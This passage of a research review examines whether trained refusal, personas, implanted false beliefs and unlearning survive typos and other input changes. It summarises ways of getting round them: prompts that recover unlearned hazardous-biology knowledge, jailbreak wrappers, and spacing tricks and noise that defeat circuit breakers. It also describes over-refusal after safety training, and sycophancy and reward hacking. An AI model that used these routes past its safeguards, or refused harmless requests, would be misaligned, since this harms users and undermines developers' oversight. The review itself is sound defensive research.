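- **Mechanistic editing:** targeted changes to the weights that link a subject to a new answer.
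- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** training on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers used three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model believed an implanted fact. To test generality, they set tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a passage, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Finally, they used linear probes to test whether the model represented the fact internally in the same way as true statements.

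Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the false facts in related tasks, but the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged, while the trained models mostly defended them. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test of six facts in Qwen3 32B, although the test did not go beyond about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

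Robustness depended heavily on how plausible the implanted fact was. Facts about recent events held up well, but facts that contradict basic science or history were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A stricter probe, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.1 8B, detected most of them and missed only the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

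These results count against a strong form of the coverage account. The training documents looked nothing like a coding task or a debate, yet the facts carried over to both. Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents was a key reason for this, which fits the milder claim that broad training generalises further than narrow training. But synthetic document fine-tuning resembles pretraining more than it resembles training on example refusals, so dispositions taught by example may not hold up as well. The judge also left out ambiguous answers, so the reported rates of belief exclude cases where the model hedged.

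### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The goal, as in refusal training, is to stop the model from giving answers it could give before. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a change to the prompt could bring the answers back. The study applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The material to forget came from news articles, the Harry Potter books and a set of texts on hazardous biology.

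The researchers identified which words in each question had contributed most to the original model's correct answer. They then added a short phrase to the question that stressed some of these words. They did not change the model's weights, and the model always chose the most probable next token. The table compares the percentage of forgotten answers that came back, averaged over the six methods, with the percentage that came back when many replies were sampled at random.

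| Material | Keywords stressed | Repeated random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| News | 51.2 | 33.8 |
| Books | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Hazardous biology | 54.4 | 31.3 |

Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model. When models still answered news questions correctly after unlearning, they relied on roughly the same words as before in 69.6% of cases, compared with 35.4% when they failed. Unlearning seems to weaken the link between the question and the answer without deleting the answer. However, recovery on news varied widely between methods, from 9.5% to 83.3%.

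The recovery rates may overstate how often the model would recover the material in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues gave the model several chances at each question by trying different sets of keywords. The biology questions were also multiple-choice, so some correct answers could be guesses. A useful control would be to stress the same keywords for a model that had never learned the material.

### The interventions differ in size and kind

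Some of these interventions are much larger than a typo, and researchers chose them in different ways.

| Trained behaviour | Change to the input | Size compared with a typo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental habits | The whole prompt reworded with the same substance | Larger, but with no new content | Mostly persisted |
| Denying true sums | Case, spacing, punctuation or brackets | About the same | Usually survived case and spacing changes, but not brackets |
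| Personas | An instruction to drop the role | Larger, with new content | Mostly persisted after fine-tuning |
| Implanted facts | A warning that the fact is false, or a four-turn debate | Much larger, with new arguments | Mostly persisted if the fact was plausible |
| Unlearning | A phrase that stresses keywords, chosen for each question | Larger, with a short new instruction | Failed for 31% to 54% of answers |

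A persona that survives a direct order to drop it may still fail when the prompt contains a few typos. The order is in clean English, and the model can parse it correctly and still not follow it. A typo doesn't instruct the model to change its behaviour, but it may remove a cue that the behaviour depends on.

If the pattern in the table is real, it has at least two possible explanations. One is that refusal and unlearning suppress something the model learned in pretraining, while personas and implanted facts add something. Implanted facts that contradict basic science are brittle, which fits this idea because they conflict with strong existing knowledge. But Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of denying true sums also overrides existing knowledge, and it survived most changes in spacing and punctuation.

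The other explanation is that some behaviours apply to every reply, while others depend on a particular kind of input. In persona training, every preferred reply shows the persona, so the model doesn't need to detect anything in the prompt. Refusal depends on detecting harm, which may also be why it survived unusual token splits less well than fluent answering did. The existing studies can't separate these explanations because they used different models and changed the input in different ways.

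### Few direct tests exist

No published study appears to test whether typos, dialect or informal spelling weaken a trained persona, an implanted fact or resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Hofmann and colleagues' work on hidden dialect prejudice comes closest, but dialect also carries social information. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a small spelling change made a planted response tied to a phrase less frequent but did not eliminate it.

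Studies that use typos on fine-tuned models mostly measure skills. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) adds typos and deletions to articles that fine-tuned models process, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* uses typos in coding, maths and knowledge tests. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores on maths problems fell from about 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate. A lower maths score doesn't show whether typos would also make a model drop a persona or stop defending an implanted fact.

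### The missing comparison

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come nearest to a fair comparison of dispositions. They trained unsafe advice and sycophancy into the same five models, in separate runs, and measured how often each appeared on topics outside the training data. Sycophancy appeared on new topics almost as often as on the training topic, while unsafe advice carried over less. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to sycophancy. Two dispositions in the same models can therefore generalise differently. However, the study changed the topic of the inputs rather than adding noise, and the new topics were not all the same for both dispositions.

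The comparison that would settle the question needs several dispositions trained into one base model, all tested with the same typos. It also needs a fair measure, because the behaviours will appear at different rates on clean input. Mukherjee and colleagues convert rates to a scale based on the normal distribution. Applied to typos, the same conversion gives

shift = Φ⁻¹(rate on clean input) − Φ⁻¹(rate with typos)

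where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate back into a distance from the threshold. The table uses invented rates.

| Behaviour | Clean input | With typos | Drop in percentage points | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 | 1.0 |
| Persona | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 | 1.0 |
| Implanted fact | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The typos moved the underlying scores for the persona and refusal by the same distance, but the persona fell by far more percentage points because it started closer to the threshold. The implanted fact is more robust than either. These comparisons assume that the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, so an experimenter should also compare behaviours that start at similar rates.

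Much of the material for this experiment already exists. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) released 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each has one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Each quirk was trained in with seven methods, adjusted so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. The models were built to test interpretability methods, but an experimenter could add typos to the same prompts. The models' ordinary refusals could serve as a fourth behaviour if the extra training left them intact. All three quirks depend on the topic, so the experiment would also need a persona that applies to every reply.

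These models are very small, so a control for comprehension is essential. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, a 10% typo rate reduced the average score of the smallest Gemma model by 9.9% and that of the largest by 3.7%. The kind of typo also matters. At a 40% typo rate, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 42.7 on maths problems when the typos imitated real typing and 26.0 when they ignored the keyboard layout. *perturber* (2026), a tool that alters prompts with typos, changes of register and paraphrases, could apply the same alterations to every test set.

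If typos shifted every trained disposition more than they shifted pretrained abilities, the cause would probably be fine-tuning itself. If only refusal shifted that much, the cause would more likely be its dependence on detecting harm. If the size of the shift varied more between training methods than between quirks, developers might be able to make the same quirk more robust by training it differently.

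## Training on altered inputs

The most direct way to make a trained behaviour persist when the input is messy is to include messy text in the training data. Researchers have tried this with typos in coding models. They have mostly trained chat models on inputs with added text, such as jailbreak instructions or a user's mistaken opinion. This training often works on changes like those in the training data, but it can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Nobody appears to have published a trial that trains a model to refuse harmful requests containing ordinary typos.

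### Data augmentation with one prompt

Data augmentation adds altered copies of a training prompt to the training data, each paired with the original desired reply. A developer usually makes the copies with a program. For example, several altered copies of "How long should I boil an egg?" would all be paired with the reply "About ten minutes for a firm yolk."

| Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | About ten minutes for a firm yolk. |
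| how long should i boil an egg | About ten minutes for a firm yolk. |
| How long shoudl I boil an egg? | About ten minutes for a firm yolk. |
| How lomg shuold I biol an eg? | About ten minutes for a firm yolk. |

The model then trains on all four pairs. If y is the reply and x′ is one of the prompts, training minimises

average over x′ of [ −log π(y | x′) ]

If the model gives the reply a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt and 0.5 after the misspelled one, the loss terms are 0.11 and 0.69. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by raising the probability of the reply after the misspelled prompt.

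To train refusal, a developer would pair harmful requests with refusals. The training data would also need misspelled harmless prompts with helpful replies, because if only the harmful requests had typos, the model could do well in training by refusing all misspelled text.

### Code models trained on perturbed prompts

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of this kind. The researchers used about 30,000 pairs of programming instructions and solutions, and altered the instructions in nine ways. Three changed characters (typos, swapped letters and odd capitals), three changed words and three rewrote sentences. They fine-tuned five coding models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and ran one of them at two levels of numerical precision.

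The table shows the average percentage of HumanEval problems that the models solved on the first attempt. The last column is the share of the clean score lost under perturbation, averaged over the models.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean prompts | Perturbed prompts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Clean instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Perturbed instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

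Fine-tuning on clean instructions produced nearly all the improvement on perturbed prompts. This is evidence that fine-tuned behaviour also works on input that isn't clean. Supervised fine-tuning also helped models answer prompts that were split into tokens in unusual ways.

Training on perturbed inputs raised the score on perturbed prompts by just 0.5 points and lowered the score on clean ones by 1.0 point. The relative loss makes the benefit look larger because it also falls when the clean score falls. Based on the table's average scores, the relative loss drops from about 15% to 10%, and more than half of that drop comes from the lower clean score.

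The results for individual models varied widely around the averages. Training on perturbed inputs raised CodeLlama 7B's score on perturbed prompts from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered its score on clean prompts by 2.4 points. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models, did worse on both kinds of prompt after the same training.

The main test used the same nine methods as the training, so it included no new type of perturbation. Liu and colleagues did test new types on StarCoderBase 1B. After training on character changes alone, the model solved 15.6% of problems with character changes, compared with 14.3% after clean training. But it handled other kinds of noise less well than after clean training. It solved 15.2% of problems with changed words, down from 18.4%, and also did worse on rewritten sentences. Training on typos alone did not help even with typos. The model solved 16.8% of those problems,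 compared with 17.5% after clean training. These differences are small and come from one small model and 161 problems, so some could be chance.

The researchers also varied the proportion of perturbed examples and found the best balance between clean and perturbed scores at 50% to 70%. They did not test heavier or lighter noise than the models had trained on, or prompts in other languages. They measured only coding skill, so their results do not show whether the same training would protect refusal.

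### Adversarial training and weaker noise

Adversarial training generates attacks on a model during training and teaches the model to refuse them. Vega and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr 7B that had been trained this way on harmful requests ending in optimised strings, each 20 tokens long. In their tests, they replaced these with random strings of 5 to 50 characters (25 characters came to about 22 tokens).

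This model had not been trained on random strings, and most of the strings also had a length that was new to it. It was still safer against them than the original Zephyr, and somewhat safer under the study's other random changes. Its advantage grew with the length of the string, even somewhat past 25 characters, but faded for shorter strings, so the protection extended to heavier noise than the training had used but only partly to lighter noise.

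When the researchers added random strings to 80 ordinary, harmless questions, the trained model refused more of them as the strings got longer, until the refusal rate levelled off at about 25 characters. Many of these refusals used the exact sentence from the adversarial training. The model seems to have learned, in part, to refuse in response to a long run of gibberish, a surface cue that is weaker in short strings.

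Coverage therefore depends on more than distance from the training examples. In image classification, adversarial training usually protects against changes up to the size of those used in training, but not against larger ones. Here, a language model trained on heavy noise handled light noise poorly. If the result applies to typos, training on badly garbled requests might not protect a model against a request with one misspelled word. The training would need several levels of noise, including very light noise, with harmless prompts at each level so that noise does not predict refusal. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and unlike a typo, a string added after a request leaves the words of the request intact.

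### Consistency training on outputs and activations

Consistency training uses the model's own response to the clean prompt as its target, whereas data augmentation requires someone to choose the target reply in advance. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training. Both pair a clean prompt x with a wrapped prompt x̃, which is the same prompt with extra text such as a role-play scenario or the user's opinion.

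Output-based consistency training starts by generating a reply y to the clean prompt. It then trains the model to give the same reply to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

−log π(y | x̃)

This is the same calculation as in data augmentation, and only the source of y is different.

Activation-based consistency training compares the model's internal states while it reads the two prompts. It minimises

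average over layers and positions of ‖ h(x̃) − h₀(x) ‖²

where h(x̃) is the current model's state for the wrapped prompt and h₀(x) is the original model's state for the clean one. Because h₀(x) is fixed, only the response to the wrapped prompt has to move. The comparison covers just the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, since training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

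The researchers first checked that matching internal states could work. They copied the states from clean questions into Gemma 2 2B while it processed versions of the same questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

Both methods define good behaviour differently from training on a fixed set of refusals. A fixed refusal specifies the right response, so it can correct a model that complies with the clean request, whereas consistency training only requires the responses to match and so can't add a refusal that the model doesn't already give. But consistency training keeps its targets up to date. If a developer changes the refusal policy or improves the model, the next round of training uses the new replies, while a fixed dataset would still contain the old ones.

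Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general form of this approach. Instead of scoring each reply separately, they score how well the replies to related prompts fit together, and maximise

ordinary training objective + λ × expected consistency

where λ sets how much consistency matters. The ordinary objective is necessary because consistency alone has trivial solutions. A model that refused every prompt would be perfectly consistent.

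### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

To train models against sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues added a user's preference for a wrong answer to questions from three datasets. They then tested the models on new questions from MMLU with a similar type of added text.

For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in role-play scenarios, added text, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The tests used other harmful requests in both familiar and new wrappers. The results combine both kinds of wrapper, so they don't show how much protection carried over to new ones.

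The table compares the original Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking mode off, to three trained versions. The fixed replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo for sycophancy and Gemini 2.0 Flash for jailbreaks. The harmful requests come from ClearHarm and WildguardTest. The harmless requests come from XSTest and WildJailbreak and resemble harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies to both kinds of request.

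| Measure (%) | Original | Output-based | Activation-based | Fixed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 81.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 66.4 |
| Attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 11.2 |
| Attack success, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 | 13.9 |
| Answers harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Answers harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 | 87.5 |

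Output-based training stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but improved resistance to sycophancy by only about 3 points. It also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts that look harmful. On WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks, the share it answered fell by 25 points. The drop on XSTest is less certain because that test had only 86 prompts. The researchers chose the training settings by balancing safety against helpfulness, and some other settings gave smaller gains with fewer needless refusals. They expect that adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data would help, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

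Activation-based training kept more helpful answers on WildJailbreak than output-based training did, but prevented far fewer attacks. The two methods also change the model differently. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, output-based training moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, even though the replies became more alike.

For jailbreaks, training on the model's own replies was not clearly better than training on fixed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash allowed a few more attacks when trained on fixed replies, but it kept more helpful answers. In Gemma 3 4B, fixed replies cut attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while output-based consistency training, which uses the model's own replies, cut it only to 33.7%. The evidence for using the model's own replies is stronger for sycophancy, where the fixed replies came from a much weaker model and training on them lowered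 MMLU accuracy by 24 points.

### Why gains on wrappers may not apply to typos

The drop from 67.8% to 2.9% is strong evidence about wrappers but almost none about typos or dialect. A wrapper leaves the words of the request intact, so the model can learn to find the request and ignore the text around it. A typo changes the request itself, so the model has to recognise the misspelled word.

Typos would also cause a practical problem for activation-based training, which compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. A typo in the last word would leave almost no tokens to compare. The closest existing trial to consistency training on misspelled requests is the repair for Hindi-English phonetic spelling, which avoided this problem by averaging the model's internal states for each prompt.

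### Training on the model's own replies to altered prompts

Output-based training generates its target replies once, before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write a new reply to the altered prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model then scored the reply as if it answered the clean prompt. For each token y_t, training reduces the difference

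δ_t = log π(y_t | x̃, earlier tokens) − log π₀(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose the model starts complying with a wrapped request, using an opening token that it gives a probability of 60%. If the frozen copy gives that token only 1% after the clean request, δ is ln(0.60/0.01) ≈ 4.1, a large penalty. If both then give the next token about 90%, its penalty is close to 0. If safety training is shallow, the frozen copy will also tend to continue a compliant reply, so this method should correct mainly the opening. Training on examples that turn back partway through a harmful reply addresses what follows a bad opening more directly.

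The researchers compared the method with output-based training on three models for each task. For sycophancy, they used 6,000 MMLU questions that were new to the models, with the same kind of biased statement as in training. The models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after output-based training and 8.1% after on-policy training.

For jailbreaks, the models were trained on 100 HarmBench requests rewritten by PAIR and tested on 100 new requests rewritten the same way. On-policy and output-based training both reduced attack success from 32–38% to at most 4%, so this test barely separates them. In a harder test, a separate attacker was trained against each model and could produce wrappers unlike those in the training data. These attackers succeeded on 97% of new requests to the original models and about 1% after on-policy training. For output-based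 training against these attackers, the paper's results section reports a 5% success rate, but its abstract implies 13% and its introduction gives 87%. On-policy training appears more robust, but by how much is unclear.

The methods differ more clearly in how much capability the model loses. Jailbreak training with the output-based method reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, maths and instruction-following, while the on-policy method preserved much more of its ability. After sycophancy training, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with the output-based method and at most about 7 with the on-policy one. Output-based training had barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score, so the loss must depend heavily on the model and the training setup. On-policy training takes more computation because the model has to write new replies throughout.

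Han and colleagues report that output-based training made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests than on-policy training did. On-policy training can also cause needless refusals. In a third task, which taught models to mention safety risks, on-policy training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions from 0.89 to 0.81. The safety topics in that test were absent from training, and on-policy training did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three models. None of the tests perturbed inputs with typos, dialect or another language.

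### Comparing targets inside the model

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four things that consistency training can match: the reply, the internal state after each layer, the activations inside each feed-forward part, and the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. On sycophancy tests, matching something inside the model usually worked better than matching replies. Only matching replies worked against harmful reply openings, which it blocked completely in the test built for them. It was also the only method that reduced signs of frustration when users repeatedly rejected the model's answers.

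The researchers also tested whether protection carried over to kinds of pressure absent from training. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, frustration is scored from 0 to 10, and the last column shows how much a harmful opening increases compliance.

| Training (what it matched) | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Frustration | Harmful openings |
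|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy (feed-forward activations) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks (replies) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration (replies) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Jailbreak training more than halved sycophancy, although it included no sycophantic prompts. But training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Scores on MMLU and on a test of conversation barely changed after any of the training, so ordinary capability checks would have missed the increase in jailbreaks.

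Training on typos could backfire in the same way. If all the misspelled examples were harmless questions with helpful answers, the model might learn to overlook spelling mistakes and help even with harmful requests. If they were all harmful requests with refusals, it might refuse harmless misspelled requests too. Including both kinds would encourage the model to respond based on what each request means.

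The jailbreak result in the table also conflicts with earlier evidence. Irpan and colleagues reduced jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% in Gemma 3 27B by matching replies, while the same general method made no useful difference here. The tests differed, however. Attacks on the untrained model succeeded 76.4% of the time in their test and 49% in this one. The result may also depend on training details that neither test isolates.

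### When the reply to the clean prompt is bad

Consistency training can spread bad behaviour as well as good. Suppose a model gives a bad reply to 5% of clean prompts and 40% of altered ones. If training made its response to each altered prompt match its response to the clean one, the rate on altered prompts would fall to 5%. If the rate on clean prompts were 60% instead, the same training would raise the rate on altered prompts to 60%.

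*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this risk on models deliberately trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, the researchers fine-tuned models on maths problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. The researchers applied seven consistency methods to these models, including output-based and activation-based training. In both training and tests, the added text was the user's wrong answer.

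Activation-based training raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and the rate fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Output-based training raised it by 10.0 points on average, but the rate fell in 7 of 20 runs, so that increase could be due to chance. Both methods greatly reduced other faults. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell by 55.2 points with activation-based training and 48.5 points with output-based training.

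Africa and Mani attribute the contrast between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the models' starting points. In the earlier trial, the models' replies to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, while the deliberately trained models were already sycophantic and often produced bad training targets. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In the example pair Africa and Mani publish, the clean prompt only asks for the answer to a maths problem, so there is no mistaken user for the model to agree with.

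The risk may also be smaller for an assistant that has already been instruction-tuned. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in runs that started from Llama base models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in runs that started from the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training also raised scores on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful compliance, in 489 of 494 runs, and the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113. StrongREJECT also scores the quality of answers, so part of this rise could come from better answers rather than fewer refusals.

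Developers can reduce the risk by checking the clean replies before using them as targets, as the Gemini trial did by keeping only requests that the model had refused in their clean form. It also matters which response training is allowed to change. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a method that anchors training to a reference prompt with one that pulls all versions of a prompt towards each other. It scores how consistently a model responds well across variants of a prompt. Pulling the versions towards each other lowered this score on familiar safety prompts from 71% to 35%, because training could make the good response worse instead of improving the bad ones. Anchoring raised the score on unfamiliar safety prompts from 14% to 61%. A consistency trial on typos would therefore need to hold the response to the clean spelling fixed, so that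 the model can't become consistent by complying with both versions.

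## Changing internal representations or pretraining

Training on altered inputs works best for the alterations that developers thought to include. Two other approaches don't require them to predict what users will type. Developers can disturb the model's internal state during training, so that it has to learn to behave well despite the disturbance. They can also begin safety training during pretraining, which covers far more kinds of text than fine-tuning does. Both approaches have made models harder to attack, but researchers have hardly tested them with typos or dialect.

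### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training alternates between two steps. Suppose an early part of the model, f, turns a prompt x into internal activations, and the rest of the model turns those into a reply. The first step looks for a disturbance that makes the model misbehave. If ỹ is a harmful reply, this means choosing δ to minimise

−log π(ỹ | f(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second step keeps this δ in place and updates the model's weights to minimise

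−log π(y | f(x) + δ)

where y is a refusal. The bound ε matters because, without it, the search could turn the activations into those of an unrelated prompt, and the model would learn to refuse that too.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers at once, with a separate bound for each, and only at the prompt positions. They also perturbed the input token embeddings. To preserve ordinary behaviour in Llama 3 8B, they penalised changes in its predictions on harmless conversations. The table compares the result with ordinary refusal training. The first four rows show attack success rates and the last shows accuracy, all in per cent.

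| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Requests rewritten by PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Reply starts with harmful words | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on the last two attacks, but only the version with disturbances also helped against PAIR, and it took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. The attack success rates may all be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that in some cases most of the replies their judge flagged were false positives.

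A typo also disturbs the activations. If the disturbance is smaller than ε, and the training worked for every disturbance that small, the model should still refuse. Rotating an activation vector by an angle φ without changing its length moves it by 2 sin(φ/2) times that length. David and colleagues measured rotations of 43° to 56° at a misspelled token and 4.7° at the end of the prompt. If the length stays the same, these move the vector by about 73% to 94% of its length at the misspelled token and about 8% at the end of the prompt. A modest ε could therefore cover a typo's effect at the end of the prompt but not at the misspelled word. A typo can also change the number of tokens, so that the clean and misspelled activations no longer line up.

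None of the study's jailbreak tests used typos. However, Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The method worked without knowledge of the trigger, so disturbing activations can change how a model responds to inputs its developers never saw.

Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions inside Llama 2 7B. They used an earlier version of the method, which perturbs one layer and does not target a particular harmful reply. They computed the differences between the model's internal states for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then split these differences into components. The two largest components explained 74% of the variance after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the ordinary chat model and 49% in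 a model trained with perturbations only to its input vectors.

The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The latent-trained model still refused 17%, the chat model 20% and the model trained on disturbed input vectors 38%. The gap between 17% and 20% could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that latent training made the model more vulnerable to this attack. The latent-trained model's direction was the most effective at removing refusal from all three models.

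A refusal signal more concentrated in one direction could make refusal more robust to typos by giving it a wider margin. It could also make refusal more fragile, because a typo that weakens that direction would weaken nearly all of the refusal. Removing the direction completely doesn't show which effect occurs.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, targeted the harmful reply instead of the request. Their training changes the internal states that accompany harmful text, so that the model can't continue writing it. If h is the state in the model being trained and h₀ the state in a frozen copy, the two parts of the loss are

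L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text

The first part reaches 0 when the new state is at right angles to the old one. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both parts. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers kept only the replies from the harmful examples, because the users' requests might have triggered the model's existing refusals.

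The attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, averaged over ten tests, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The tests included plain requests and direct attacks on the model's internal state. With translated requests, the average rate fell from 19.3% to 3.5%. The average score on a set of standard ability tests fell only from 68.8 to 68.3. The training data included the harmless questions in XSTest, so results on that set can't show whether the model refuses other harmless questions more often.

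In principle, circuit breakers shouldn't depend on how a request is spelled, since the harmful answer is the same. But Hughes and colleagues still got harmful answers to 52% of requests by trying up to 10,000 altered copies of each, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) also reports that outside evaluators got past the defence by changing the spacing of harmful text. It gives no success rate, but concludes that the original tests may have overestimated the method's robustness.

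If all requests were equally easy, a 0.007% chance of success per attempt would produce a 52% success rate over 10,000 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request and got at least one success for 50% of requests, according to their language-model judge.

### Random noise in activations

Adding random noise takes less computation than searching for the worst disturbance. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added noise to one layer at a time while 12 open models replied to 100 harmful requests. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests when noise was added to the most vulnerable layer, and 96% of requests succeeded with noise in at least one layer. The corresponding figures for the base model were 69% and 99%. The two versions differed far more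 without noise, so noise made the fine-tuned model behave more like its base model, as expected under the thin-change account.

Gu and colleagues scaled the noise to have the same spread as the activations, so it is about as long as the internal state, although they call these disturbances small. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so adding the noise turns the state by roughly 45°. They added noise before every token of the reply, whereas a typo has a similar effect only near the altered token.

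The 96% figure also counts a request as a success if adding noise to any one of the model's 32 layers worked, and the automated judge matched human labels on only 79 of 100 replies. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, with errors independent across layers, it would report at least one success for 81% of requests that the model always refused.

The researchers then trained the models to give their original safe replies despite noise in the vulnerable layers. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, choosing the mix so that accuracy on a common-sense test fell by no more than 5 points. They used AdvBench and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, to test whether the gains carried over to other data. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned models, in per cent.

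| Model | Success with noise | Success on AdvBench | Success on HEx-PHI | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57 → 22 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 16.1 | 76 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 → 9 | 7.4 → 1.9 | 62.8 → 15.7 | 91 → 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 28 | 45.5 → 44.5 | 37.1 → 33.4 | 82 → 79 |

The gains carried over well in Qwen but hardly at all in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the new weights made up only a tenth of the final mix. The 45.5% starting rate for Llama 3.1 8B is puzzling because Gu and colleagues describe its success rate on other AdvBench requests without noise as extremely low. The two tests may have used different settings, so these columns are weak evidence about ordinary typed requests.

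### Noise in weights and zeroth-order optimisation

A developer can also make refusal less sensitive to changes in the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did this with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the direction of each update by testing the model with slightly altered weights. For weights θ, a random vector v and a small step β, the estimate is

[ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / (2β) × v

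where f is the safety loss. If the loss is higher at θ + βv, the update moves the weights the other way. On average, this lowers the loss across a neighbourhood of θ instead of at θ alone, so small changes to the weights should do less damage.

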